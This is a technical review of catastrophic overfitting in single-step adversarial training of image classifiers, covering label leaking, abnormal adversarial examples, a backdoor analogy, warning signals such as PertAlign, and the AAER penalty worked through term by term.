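In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) tested three single-step training attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each with and without a random start. The third attack raises the probability of the most confusing class, which is the wrong class to which the network gives the highest probability. None of the test attacks in the table used a random start.

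| Training attack | Random start in training | Clean | FGSM | Seven-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | no | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| Least likely class | no | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Least likely class | yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% |
| Most confusing class | no | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% |
| Most confusing class | yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% |

The network in the first row had come to depend on the perturbation. It classified nearly every FGSM-perturbed image correctly, but only 55.2% of clean images. Its accuracy was only 56.2% on FGSM images computed on an ordinarily trained network, so it had learned to respond to something specific to perturbations computed on itself.

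A random start stopped the leaking for both FGSM and the least-likely-class attack. This makes sense if the network recognises a pattern, because noise partly covers the pattern and changes the point at which training computes the gradient. But Wang and Zhang saw leaking again when they trained with budgets of 12/255 or 16/255, and for ImageNet at 16/255 they switched to a two-step attack.

### A loss ratio below one

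Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, compared losses instead of predictions, which brought them closer to the later definition of an abnormal example. They divided the loss on perturbed images by the loss on the corresponding clean images, so a working attack gives a ratio above one.

In FGSM training of a small network on MNIST, the ratio first rose and then fell quickly, dropping below one after about 2,000 weight updates. From then on, the attack made the images easier overall. In PGD training, the ratio rose and levelled off.

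A ratio computed over many images doesn't show how many of them are abnormal. Suppose three images have clean losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 4.0, and the attack changes these to 0.3, 0.3 and 2.0. The ratio is 2.6/4.2, or 0.62, although only one of the three losses fell. A few large rises can also outweigh many small falls and keep the ratio above 1. Vivek and Babu could therefore detect only that the attack had failed overall. Lin and colleagues later classified individual examples by the change in their loss.

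Vivek and Babu also tracked the loss on a fixed set of FGSM images computed on an ordinarily trained network. This loss began to rise at about the time the ratio began to fall. The network was getting worse at resisting perturbations computed on another network, while those computed on itself became harmless. Vivek and Babu described this as overfitting and concluded that the network learns to prevent single-step attacks from generating adversarial examples.

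That conclusion differs from label leaking. A perturbation can be harmless because the network has learned to recognise it, or because it points in a direction that wouldn't harm any network's accuracy. Na and colleagues have some evidence for the second possibility. At a perturbation size of 16/255, an ordinary network correctly classified 16.2% of the FGSM images computed on another ordinary network, but 31.6% of those computed on an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network had never trained on such perturbations, so it couldn't have learned to recognise them. But part of the gap may arise because attacks often transfer better between networks trained in the same way.

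To reduce the overfitting, Vivek and Babu used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Dropout is usually placed only after the fully connected layers near the output, but this had done little for robustness. They placed it after every non-linear layer and lowered the dropout probability steadily from a high value to zero. For CIFAR-10, the probability began at 0.5 and reached zero halfway through training. The loss ratio no longer fell on MNIST or on a similar dataset of clothing pictures. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against seven-step PGD was 45.66%, compared with 0.09% for plain FGSM training and 47.23% for PGD training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.04% to 82.01%.

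### Taking the label out of the perturbation

*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) returns to the idea that the perturbation carries information. It separates a single-step adversarial example into data-information, from the image, and self-information, from the perturbation. When a network learns the self-information, which the paper calls self-fitting, some of its convolution channels respond to the perturbation and others to the image. *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a related effect called label flipping, in which the FGSM noise works against the attack's aim of maximising the loss.

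If self-information includes the class, a perturbation computed for one image should also affect other images. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) tested this on collapsed networks by computing the FGSM perturbation for an input with no content, such as a uniform grey image, as if it belonged to a chosen class. Adding this perturbation to other images could make the network much more likely to assign them to that class, even though the perturbation should have lowered the class's probability.

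The evidence for a pattern shared across images is much stronger at a budget of 16/255 than at 8/255. At 16/255, one measure of transfer averaged 81.8% for perturbations from a mid-grey image and 50.7% for perturbations computed on random noise, though the grey-image figure varied widely between runs. At 8/255, the averages were 53.5% and 48.7%.

The same researchers use the grey image in a training method called LIET, short for Label Information Elimination Training:

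1. For each class c, compute the FGSM perturbation of a grey image as if its label were c. This gives a class pattern, LI_c.
2. For each training image x with label y, either add LI_y or subtract it, with equal probability.
3. Compute the FGSM perturbation δ at this altered image.
4. Remove the class pattern again and train on x + δ.

Steps 2 and 3 resemble a random start, except that the starting point moves along the direction most likely to contain the label. Because the pattern is sometimes present and sometimes reversed when training computes the gradient, the resulting perturbation should contain it less consistently. LIET also replaces some of the pattern's entries with random values and recomputes the patterns every 10 batches on CIFAR-10. Other kinds of starting noise also help, possibly because they too disturb a pattern common to a class.

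LIET has other parts that could prevent a collapse without removing any label. A second loss term penalises differences between the predictions for x and x + δ, which smooths the loss surface. The method also softens the training labels, so the network is no longer trained towards full confidence in the true class, and averages the weights over time. LIET's accuracy alone therefore can't show that leaked labels were the problem. The transfer experiment is better evidence because it uses collapsed networks trained with plain FGSM.

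### Collapse as a weak backdoor

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a collapsed network to one with a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and labels them with a class of the attacker's choice. The trained network works normally on ordinary images but predicts that class whenever the trigger appears. Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations become triggers for the true class.

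Zhao and colleagues first looked for separate pathways through the network for the image and the perturbation, an idea from the group's earlier *Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024). They trained with RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and compared the sign patterns that the attack produced for different classes. At epoch 5, while training was stable, the patterns differed clearly between classes. At epoch 20, after the collapse, the distributions of patterns for different classes overlapped completely. They infer that a new pathway that does not separate the classes had come to dominate the gradient.

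The inference is indirect, since the test compares perturbations and doesn't locate a pathway inside the network. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a trigger, because a trigger for the true class has to differ between classes. Zhao and colleagues reply that only a small part of the perturbation is class-specific.

Their second test looks for that component. During training, they keep a running average of the sign patterns for each class and add a term to the loss that rewards patterns for differing from their class average:

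$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = -\alpha\,\big\|\delta_{\text{sign}}^{\,t} - \delta_{\text{mom}}^{\,t}\big\|_2$$

δ_sign is the sign pattern of an image of class t, δ_mom is the average for that class, and α sets the strength of the term. A sign pattern doesn't change when the weights move by a tiny amount, so the printed formula gives the weights no gradient. The experiments presumably used a smooth substitute. RS-FGSM ended at 0.00% accuracy against PGD-10 without the term, but reached 33.99% with it and did not collapse. The term also worked on CIFAR-100 and with another single-step method.

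Zhao and colleagues take this to confirm that universal class triggers exist. But the term also makes perturbations more varied, and Teymourian and colleagues would expect variety to help whether or not the perturbations contain labels. Adding the averaged class patterns to unrelated images, as in the grey-image experiment, would be a more direct test.

#### Noise that lowers the loss on purpose

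Abnormal adversarial examples most closely resemble unlearnable data. In 2021 Huang and colleagues devised a way to make photographs of little use as training data by adding small perturbations that lower the training loss, the reverse of the inner maximisation, while leaving the labels unchanged. A network trained on the altered images learns to recognise the perturbations and does badly on clean images. The perturbation in an abnormal example also lowers the loss, but by accident.

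Zhao and colleagues ran experiments on unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10. In one, all images of a class received the same noise. The table shows accuracy on clean images after ordinary training, adversarial training, and ordinary training with a penalty on unusual weights. Zhao and colleagues designed this penalty to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

| Training method | Noise budget 4/255 | Noise budget 6/255 | Noise budget 8/255 |
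|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.50% | 10.05% | 9.85% |
| Adversarial training | 86.95% | 86.89% | 86.32% |
| Ordinary training with weight penalty | 86.71% | 86.48% | 46.57% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so ordinary training learned nothing useful about clean images at the two larger budgets. In another experiment, where each image had its own noise, ordinary training reached 13.58%. Adding uniform random noise to the images raised this to 94.22%, much as a random start stops label leaking in FGSM training.

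Most collapsed networks still do well on clean images, unlike networks trained on unlearnable data. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a weaker trigger. They observe that weak unlearnable noise also barely reduces clean accuracy, and that accuracy falls as the noise gets stronger. Wang and Zhang's FGSM-trained network is between the two extremes, with a clean accuracy of 55.2%.

#### Borrowing defences against backdoors

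Zhao and colleagues also adapted methods designed to remove backdoors. When a network collapsed, they trained it for one epoch on clean images and then resumed adversarial training. With RS-FGSM at 16/255, all three runs were stable when they adjusted all the weights in that epoch, but all three failed when they adjusted only the first layers. Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return after such repairs.

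Their longer-lasting remedy is the weight penalty in the table. Collapsed networks had some weights far from the average of their layer, so the penalty targets these outliers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{w \in W_l} \exp\!\Big(\frac{|w-\bar w_l|}{\bar w_l+\alpha}-\eta\Big)\,|w-\bar w_l|$$

W_l is the set of weights in convolutional layer l, and w̄_l is their average absolute value. The tiny constant α prevents division by zero, and η is 10. A weight whose distance from w̄_l is five times w̄_l has its deviation multiplied by about 0.007, so the penalty hardly affects it. At fifteen times w̄_l, the factor is about 148. With this penalty, RS-FGSM ended with 36.21% accuracy against PGD-10 and 15.70% against AutoAttack at 16/255, and all three runs were stable. An ordinary penalty on the squared weights did not prevent the collapse.

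The weight penalty failed on unlearnable data at 8/255. Zhao and colleagues found that a network can associate strong noise with a label without developing outlying weights. Such weights may therefore accompany one way of learning a trigger but not others.

### Leaked labels or curvature

The two explanations are compatible. Every abnormal example involves an overshoot, even when the loss falls because the network detects the perturbation. But an overshoot can also occur without this detection, because the loss can curve around a single image without any pattern shared by its class.

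The evidence is mixed where the two explanations predict different results. Curvature around individual images does not explain why a perturbation from a grey image would pull other images towards a class, so the transfer at 16/255 favours the leaked-label explanation. The weak transfer at 8/255 suggests that shared patterns matter less at that size, even though plain FGSM training still collapses.

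The results at different step sizes also suggest different explanations for the two networks. The ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones at every tested size from 2/255 to 16/255. A pattern that the network can recognise at many strengths would explain this, and training at random budgets would have encouraged it to learn one. The collapsed CIFAR-10 network of Teymourian and colleagues was trained at a fixed budget, and its accuracy was 38% at 3/255 but 91% at 5/255. That looks more like a fold in the loss surface at a particular distance, although a pattern that the network recognises only above a certain strength could produce the same jump.

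Later evidence also conflicts with the original explanation for why iterative attacks don't cause label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues presumed that these attacks produce more varied perturbations. When Zhao and colleagues compared perturbations within each class, those from FGSM training were less alike than those from PGD training, yet the FGSM-trained network's predictions were more uniform. Uniform perturbations therefore can't be the whole reason that single-step training fails. A simpler explanation for why PGD training avoids the problem is that its short steps are less likely to overshoot when the loss surface is curved.

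## Whether these examples cause the collapse or only mark it

A gradient step that overshoots spoils one training example, while catastrophic overfitting destroys robustness on almost every image. Lin and colleagues connect the two by arguing that training on abnormal examples makes the network produce more of them. Their evidence is a detailed record of one collapse and an experiment that left the abnormal examples out of training.

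### Counts, losses and logits during a collapse

The run they recorded used RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, twice the usual budget, and collapsed in the ninth epoch. For each epoch, Lin and colleagues counted the abnormal examples and measured how much the gradient step changed the loss. They also measured how much it changed the logits, using the squared distance

$$\|f(x+\eta+\delta)-f(x+\eta)\|_2^2$$

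where f gives the list of logits for an image. The table shows each figure as a multiple of its level before the collapse.

| Measurement | Epoch 9 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of abnormal examples | 19 times | about 66 times |
| Average fall in loss on abnormal examples | 17 times | 43 times |
| Average squared change in their logits | 13 times | about 62 times |

The number of abnormal examples stayed high until the end of training. The logit distance is squared, so a 62-fold increase means the logits moved nearly eight times as far. Before the collapse, the falls in loss were too small and too rare to affect the average over all training examples, but afterwards they affected it strongly.

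Lin and colleagues also followed the ninth epoch batch by batch. Within 18 weight updates, robust accuracy fell from its peak to almost zero and the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70. If the batches held 128 images, a common size, 70 is more than half of a batch. If the count then stayed near 70, the 66-fold increase implies roughly one abnormal example per batch before the collapse.

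The epoch figures make the change look more gradual than it was. A sudden jump in the count to 66 times its old level, with 28% of the ninth epoch remaining, would make that epoch's total about 19 times the old total, as in the table.

Before the collapse, the gradient step changed the logits of normal and abnormal examples by similar amounts. This change then grew, first for the abnormal examples and an epoch later for the normal ones. Lin and colleagues conclude that the distortion starts with the abnormal examples and spreads to the rest.

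An average over an epoch can't show which group changed first when the collapse takes 18 updates. If the jump comes late in the epoch, nearly all of that epoch's abnormal examples come from the collapsed network, while most of its normal examples come from the healthy one. The average for abnormal examples would therefore rise first even if both groups changed in the same batch. Also, as soon as an image overshoots badly, it counts as abnormal and no longer raises the average for normal examples.

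### The vicious circle

Lin and colleagues explain the surge as a vicious circle:

1. Before the collapse, the loss surface is already slightly distorted, so the gradient step overshoots on a few images.
2. Training on the resulting abnormal examples distorts the surface further.
3. On a more distorted surface, the gradient step overshoots on more images and by a larger amount.
4. The number of abnormal examples therefore grows faster and faster, and the network collapses within a few updates.

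The early counts and the loss-surface plots from the eighth epoch support the claim of early distortion. But multi-step training also produces some abnormal examples, usually without a collapse, so a few of them can't be enough to cause one. For distortion and abnormal examples to keep increasing each other, training on these examples has to add distortion faster than the rest of training removes it. More distortion produces more abnormal examples almost by definition, so the argument depends on whether training on them makes the distortion worse.

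The cross-entropy loss suggests two ways these examples could cause the collapse. Training on an example pushes the true class's logit up with a strength of 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of that class. In the earlier worked example of an overshoot, the true class had a probability of 45% at the start of the step, 39% at the peak of the loss and 77% at the end. The push would have had a strength of 0.61 at the peak, but it is only 0.23 at the end of the step, where the loss is already low.

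An abnormal example might therefore do harm by taking the place of a useful one, which would have corrected the peak in the loss. Alternatively, the update on the abnormal example might do damage by deepening the dip in the loss at the end of the step. Leaving abnormal examples out of training helps to separate these possibilities, because it would stop any damage from the updates but still leave the peak uncorrected.

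Teymourian and colleagues also hold that training on abnormal examples worsens the distortion, and add that training on normal ones can help the network recover. They illustrate the idea with a drawing but don't test it separately. Networks do sometimes recover during ordinary training, so if the circle exists, such training can sometimes break it. In the 200-epoch run of Kim and colleagues, robustness returned for almost 30 epochs before the final collapse, and one of the training traces in *SORA* shows the same pattern of collapse, recovery and second collapse.

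### Leaving the abnormal examples out

When Lin and colleagues trained only on normal examples, the collapse came later but still came. So a network can collapse without training on abnormal examples. Lin and colleagues accept this. In their view a distorted network produces the abnormal examples, and discarding them does nothing to smooth the network. (Their remedy is therefore a penalty on abnormal examples, not a filter.)

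The delay is their evidence that training on abnormal examples speeds up the distortion. They describe it only in words and don't give its length or the number of runs. They also don't compare it with the effect of removing the same number of examples at random. This comparison is needed because removing any examples makes the batches smaller and changes the weight updates. Abnormal examples may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being harder to classify, so a second comparison should remove normal examples with similar losses.

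A delay in collapse after removing these examples could also be due to chance if it appears in only one or two runs. Pan found that adding measurements to training runs changed which ones collapsed, because the measurements altered the sequence of random numbers. Removing examples changes training much more directly.

A better test would be to resume training several times from the same checkpoint, saved shortly before a collapse. One run would replace each abnormal example with one made by taking a shorter step in the same direction. Another would do the same for an equal number of normal examples. Batch sizes would stay the same, and comparing the runs would show whether the abnormal examples in particular matter to the collapse.

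### Sorting examples by prediction or by loss

*Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training* sorts training examples into five groups by the network's predictions instead of the change in loss. If the network classifies the clean image correctly, it may classify the perturbed image correctly or incorrectly. If it misclassifies the clean image, it may give the perturbed image the same wrong class, the correct class or a different wrong class.

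The paper tracks these examples through RS-FGSM training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which collapsed in epoch 91. At that point, the attack almost stopped turning correct predictions into wrong ones. After the attack, the network correctly classified most of the images it had misclassified when clean, which is the label flipping mentioned earlier.

Label flipping usually goes with a lower loss, but sorting examples by label flip doesn't always give the same groups as sorting them by change in loss. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.45 and a wrong class has 0.50. If the attack lowers the true class's probability to 0.40 and leaves two wrong classes with 0.30 each, the prediction becomes correct although the loss rises from 0.80 to 0.92. The paper also compares the perturbed image with the clean one, whereas Lin and colleagues start from the noisy image.

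Sorting the examples by prediction gives a simple reason why clean accuracy survives a collapse. Once the perturbations are harmless, the perturbed images are little more than clean images with noise, so adversarial training becomes close to ordinary training. The paper describes this as an imbalance in which the outer minimisation has overpowered the inner maximisation.

That describes the state after a collapse but doesn't identify its cause. For evidence on causes, the paper compares three kinds of training:

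- attacking all images;
- attacking only images that the network already classifies correctly, and training on the others clean;
- attacking only images that the network misclassifies, and training on the others clean.

Accuracy fluctuated sharply when only the misclassified images were attacked. When only the correctly classified images were attacked, training was steadier, but robust accuracy was lower than with attacks on all images. Replacing a perturbed image with a clean one, rather than removing it, has the advantage of keeping the batch size constant. But the two restricted versions also attack different numbers of images, so the comparison can't show whether their results differ because of which images are attacked or how many.

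Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) come closer to the missing control in a longer follow-up to this work, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*. They trained with RS-FGSM at 8/255 and discarded perturbed examples whose loss was above or below a chosen limit. The table gives accuracy against PGD-10 at its best and at the end of training.

| Discarded examples | Examples kept, of 50,000 | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
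|---|---|---|---|
| Practically none | about 50,000 | 43.25% | 1.23% |
| Loss above 5 | about 49,800 | 44.09% | 1.43% |
| Loss above 4.5 | about 49,500 | 44.27% | 43.71% |
| Loss above 3 | about 31,000 | 33.21% | 33.21% |
| Loss below 0.5 | about 40,000 | 43.79% | 4.77% |
| Loss below 1 | about 30,000 | 45.50% | 44.49% |
| Loss below 1.5 | about 25,000 | 50.93% | 50.83% |

The number of discarded examples doesn't determine whether training collapses. Training collapsed when the 10,000 or so examples with the lowest losses were discarded, but it didn't when the 500 with the highest losses were. This makes it less likely that smaller batches alone delayed the collapse in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

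It also means that removing examples can help even when most of them are not abnormal. A loss above 4.5 means the true class has a probability below about 1.1%. Such an example can be abnormal only if its loss was even higher before the step. Gui and colleagues suggest that the network memorises these few extreme examples, which makes training unstable.

The low-loss end of the table fits the vicious circle better. As a network begins to collapse, the attack leaves more and more images with a low loss, and a filter that discards every loss below 1 would catch many of them. Gui and colleagues observed that the number of perturbed examples with a loss below 0.5 rose gradually in the epochs before a collapse. However, they didn't record the loss before the step, so the table can't show how many of the discarded examples were abnormal. They also don't report the spread over repeated runs. RS-FGSM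 at 8/255 collapses in some runs and not in others, so a single stable run is weak evidence that a filter works.

### What changes first

If abnormal examples started the collapse, their number should rise before robustness falls. Teymourian and colleagues compared the timing of several warning signs, including one of their own called PertAlign, short for perturbation alignment. It is the cosine of the angle between the input gradients before and after the attack step:

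$$\text{PertAlign} = \frac{g^\top g'}{\|g\|_2\,\|g'\|_2}$$

As before, g and g′ are the gradients at the noisy and the perturbed image. Training can supply both with almost no extra computation. On a linear loss surface they are identical, so their cosine is 1. A cosine near 0 means that the gradient at the start of the step carries almost no information about the gradient at the end.

For small steps, Teymourian and colleagues derive

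$$1-\text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hp)_{\perp g}\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

The vector Hp is the rate at which the gradient changes along the step, and (Hp)⊥g is its component perpendicular to g. PertAlign therefore measures how far the gradient turns. If the gradient shrank without turning, the cosine would stay at 1 until the gradient reversed. But on real images, which have thousands of pixel values, curvature in the loss surface almost always changes the gradient's direction as well as its length.

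They compared PertAlign with GradAlign, an older measure that Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced in 2020. GradAlign is the cosine similarity between the gradients at the clean image and at a randomly perturbed copy, so it measures curvature in a random direction instead of the attack direction and needs extra computation. It is usually higher than PertAlign because the loss surface tends to bend more in the attack direction. During a collapse the gap disappeared, which suggests the surface had become strongly curved in almost every direction.

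In a plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10, both alignment measures began to drop near batch 3,775. Accuracy against FGSM and accuracy against PGD did not visibly diverge until around batch 3,825. The share of abnormal examples changed after that, as did the difference between the predicted probabilities for clean and perturbed images. The paper is inconsistent about a fifth measure, the non-linearity penalty of Abad Rocamora and colleagues. According to a figure caption, it changes late, but according to the appendix, it starts to rise together with the alignment measures and peaks much later.

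The quadratic model explains why the abnormal share lags behind. The slope at the end of the step falls to zero at half the curvature that makes an example abnormal, so the alignment measures have already changed a lot by that point. As the curvature grows further, but before the example becomes abnormal, the loss partway along the step may get high enough that the prediction there is wrong, and PGD can find that point.

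So the share of abnormal examples is a late sign of a collapse, and the surge in their number can't start it. The few that exist earlier could still play a role. A single run also can't show that the order is the same for all training methods. In Lin and colleagues' run, which used twice the budget and a random start, the count rose while robustness fell.

#### How much warning there is

With batches of 128 images, fifty batches is about an eighth of an epoch. That is enough time for a program that checks every batch, but not for one that checks once per epoch. Teymourian and colleagues show PertAlign dropping during collapses on several datasets, architectures and training methods. They don't propose an alarm threshold or count false alarms, so the traces show a close association but not how well an automatic detector would work.

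Pan found a longer warning in a different cosine, the one between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. In three plain FGSM runs, it declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy against PGD-10 fell. It also became unstable much earlier. In the two runs where Pan measured this instability, the cosine's variance rose 150- to 280-fold over the last 3,000 batches, and successive values became more strongly correlated. Systems close to an abrupt transition often behave this way because they recover more and more slowly from small disturbances.

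Measurements taken once per epoch miss most of this. When Pan applied similar statistics to the published per-epoch records of 11 collapsed runs, they gave a warning in only three. A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is no better a warning, since gaps of 15 percentage points also occur in healthy runs.

There were no warning signs in one of Pan's failed runs, despite close monitoring. At the end of training, the cosine was still 0.854 and accuracy against PGD-10 on the held-out images was 59.2%, but accuracy against 50-step PGD on the test set had dropped to 25.6%. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the held-out images, in which case no measurement on them could have revealed the failure.

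### A drift that the training loss barely registers

Pan's explanation starts from the weights and doesn't mention abnormal examples. In the plain FGSM training described earlier, Pan saved the current weights w and a running average w̄ that gives more influence to recent values every 100 batches. As the current weights lost their robustness, the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy against PGD-10.

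Pan then moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights:

$$w(t) = \bar w + t\,(w-\bar w), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

At each point on the line, Pan recomputed the FGSM attack and measured the training loss and the robust accuracy. For all 12 pairs of weights, six from before the collapse and six from after it, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path. On the six paths from after the collapse, 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared, mostly beyond t = 0.6 to 0.8. The training loss was no lower at the collapsed end than at the robust end.

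Pan calls such a direction blind. If the loss is flat in some direction, gradient descent doesn't pull the weights back, and small random pushes from one batch to the next can move them a long way. On this account, the network loses robustness by drifting out of a flat region, not by finding a better solution. The change is also spread over many weights. When Pan restored the 20% of the changed weight groups that accounted for most of the difference, accuracy against PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network.

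The loss may be less flat than it looks, however, because Pan trained with a label smoothing of 0.4, which sets the target below full confidence. With ten classes and the usual convention, the target probability is 0.64 for the true class and 0.04 for each of the others, and the loss can't fall below about 1.44. If the measured loss includes this minimum, a change of 7.5% is a much larger share of what training can still reduce. At a loss of 1.80, for example, 7.5% is 0.135, more than a third of the 0.36 above the minimum.

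A flat curve also doesn't rule out a push from training. Each weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, but Pan recomputes the attack at every point on the path. An update could lower the loss on the current perturbations, and the different perturbations from the next attack could raise it again. The recomputed loss would then look flat even though every update pushed the weights the same way. With a perfect attack, this discrepancy would vanish for small weight changes, because the training gradient at the worst perturbation is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. But a single step that overshoots is far from a perfect attack, so the discrepancy can remain.

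#### Which images fail first

Pan also followed 1,000 held-out images through the collapse, attacking each one from the same starting noise every time. Pan counted an image as lost from the first of three consecutive checkpoints at which PGD-10 succeeded. Of the images that were robust at the start, 16% were lost at least 100 batches before the median image, so the sharp drop in accuracy was the steepest part of a longer decline.

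The network tended to lose the images with the smallest margins first. An image's margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. At the start of the observed period, the median margin on clean images was 1.02 for those lost early and 1.62 for the rest. A second, independently trained network lost the images in a similar order (rank correlation 0.48), so the order depends partly on the images themselves.

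This pattern could come from a collapse that starts with a few images and spreads, as in the vicious circle, or from a global change. If the loss surface bent by the same amount around every image, the model would first misclassify the images with the smallest margins. Pan doesn't record which images become abnormal, so the experiment can't show whether the images lost first are also the first on which the step overshoots.

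#### Rival or missing half

Pan's explanation competes with the vicious circle if the weights move at random. Abnormal examples are then a by-product of the weights reaching a region where the loss surface is folded and the gradient step begins to overshoot, and training on these examples makes little difference to the collapse.

Pan's own findings suggest that random movement of the weights only partly explains the collapse in plain FGSM. Pan reports that plain FGSM training also has a persistent bias, which eventually shifts the running average of the weights because averaging cancels only random movement. Resetting the weights to their average therefore doesn't fix plain FGSM, although it works for a more elaborate single-step method whose drift has no such bias.

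Training on abnormal examples could supply that push. Each such update lowers the loss at the end of the step but leaves the peak uncorrected, so repeated updates would move the weights consistently towards a more folded surface. The flat training loss would explain why nothing stops this movement, and the vicious circle would explain why it speeds up. On this reading, abnormal examples drive the collapse through feedback once the surface has begun to bend, but they don't start it.

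That combination is plausible but untested, because Pan doesn't count abnormal examples, and Lin and colleagues don't track how the weights move during training. The combination also doesn't explain the temporary recoveries, since a network with a growing number of abnormal examples and nothing to reverse the collapse should stay collapsed.

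## A penalty on abnormal examples, term by term

Discarding abnormal examples only delayed the collapse, so Lin and colleagues tried to stop the network from producing them. Their method, Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization (AAER), adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the attack's gradient step lowers the loss on some images in a batch. The versions built on RS-FGSM and N-FGSM are called RS-AAER and N-AAER.

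### One batch, from noise to update

For each batch of m images, training with AAER goes through six steps:

1. Add random noise η to every image and compute its logits and loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and take a step δ along its sign.
3. Compute the logits and loss again at x + η + δ.
4. Compare the two losses. The n images whose loss fell are abnormal, and the other m − n are normal.
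5. Compute the penalty from the two sets of losses and logits.
6. Add the penalty to the average loss at x + η + δ, and update the weights to reduce the total.

Ordinary single-step training with a random start does the same thing without steps 4 and 5. The penalty is

$$\text{AAER} = \lambda_1 \frac{n}{m}\Big[\lambda_2 D + \lambda_3 \max(V_A - V_N,\; 0)\Big]$$

D is the average fall in loss on the abnormal examples. V_A is the average squared change in their logits between x + η and x + η + δ, and V_N is the same average for the normal examples. The three λs set the strength of each part. If a batch contains no abnormal examples, the penalty is zero.

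The table shows an invented batch of eight images. Image G has the same overshoot as the earlier worked example, in which the loss fell from 0.80 to 0.26.

| Image | Loss at x + η | Loss at x + η + δ | Squared change in logits | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.8 | normal |
| B | 0.70 | 1.30 | 1.0 | normal |
| C | 1.10 | 1.60 | 0.9 | normal |
| D | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.5 | normal |
| E | 1.50 | 2.30 | 1.4 | normal |
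| F | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.4 | normal |
| G | 0.80 | 0.26 | 6.0 | abnormal |
| H | 2.00 | 1.64 | 4.0 | abnormal |

Two of the eight examples are abnormal, so n/m is 0.25. Their losses fell by 0.54 and 0.36, an average of 0.45. Their squared logit changes average 5.0, compared with 1.0 for the normal examples. For RS-AAER on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Lin and colleagues set λ₁ to 1, λ₂ to 2.5 and λ₃ to 1.5, which gives

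$$0.25 \times \big[2.5 \times 0.45 + 1.5 \times (5.0 - 1.0)\big] = 1.78$$

The average loss at x + η + δ is 1.25, so the total is 3.03, more than half of which comes from the penalty.

If a quarter of the batch were abnormal, that would suggest a collapse had already begun. In a healthy batch of 128 images with one abnormal example, the same averages would give a penalty of 0.06. The penalty would usually be even smaller, because before a collapse the step changes the logits of abnormal and normal examples by similar amounts. V_A − V_N is then close to zero, and only the loss term remains.

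### What the count can and cannot do

Gradient descent can't directly reduce n, the number of abnormal examples, although Lin and colleagues describe the penalty as reducing it. Because n is a whole number, a tiny change in the weights leaves it the same unless an image's loss after the step exactly equals its loss before. The gradient of n is therefore zero almost everywhere, and n/m only sets how strongly the other two terms act.

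Multiplying by n/m has a simple effect on the loss term. Write ℓ₀ for an image's loss at x + η and ℓ₁ for its loss at x + η + δ. D is an average over n examples, so the n cancels:

$$\lambda_1\frac{n}{m}\,\lambda_2 D = \frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2}{m}\sum_{\text{abnormal}}(\ell_0-\ell_1)$$

Each abnormal example therefore contributes in proportion to its own fall in loss, however many other abnormal examples are in the batch. Without n/m, a single abnormal example in a batch of 128 would make up the whole average and count 128 times as much.

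The number of abnormal examples can still fall as a side effect of the other terms. In the ninth epoch, when plain RS-FGSM collapsed at 16/255, RS-AAER had 29 times fewer abnormal examples than RS-FGSM. The average change in their loss was 14 times smaller, and the average squared change in their logits was 24 times smaller. These three quantities had risen 19-fold, 17-fold and 13-fold in the collapsing run, so the penalty prevented the surge and kept them at roughly 0.5 to 1.2 times their level before the collapse.

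### How the loss term changes an update

The ordinary training loss pushes ℓ₁ down on every image, while the penalty pushes it up on abnormal ones. An abnormal example contributes

$$\frac{1}{m}\Big[(1-\lambda_1\lambda_2)\,\ell_1 + \lambda_1\lambda_2\,\ell_0\Big]$$

to the total. How this affects the weights depends on whether the update also takes the gradient of ℓ₀. Lin and colleagues state that AAER needs no extra backward pass, which implies that ℓ₀ and the logits at x + η act as constants in the update. Only the outputs at the end of the step can then respond to the penalty.

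In that case, the factor 1 − λ₁λ₂ determines how an abnormal example affects training. If λ₁λ₂ is 1, the loss term cancels the example's ordinary gradient, so the update is the same as if the example had been left out of the average loss. For RS-AAER on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, λ₁λ₂ is 2.5 and the factor is −1.5, so training raises ℓ₁ instead of lowering it. Once ℓ₁ rises back to ℓ₀, the example becomes normal and the ordinary loss lowers ℓ₁ again.

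The loss term therefore tends to raise the loss at the end of the step until it equals the loss at the start. It does nothing about the peak between them, because it uses the loss only at those two points.

### How the logit term changes an update

The logit term pulls an abnormal example's logits at the end of the step back towards those at the start, and it pulls harder the further they have moved. The loss term is weaker on the examples whose loss the step has lowered most, because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident in the true class.

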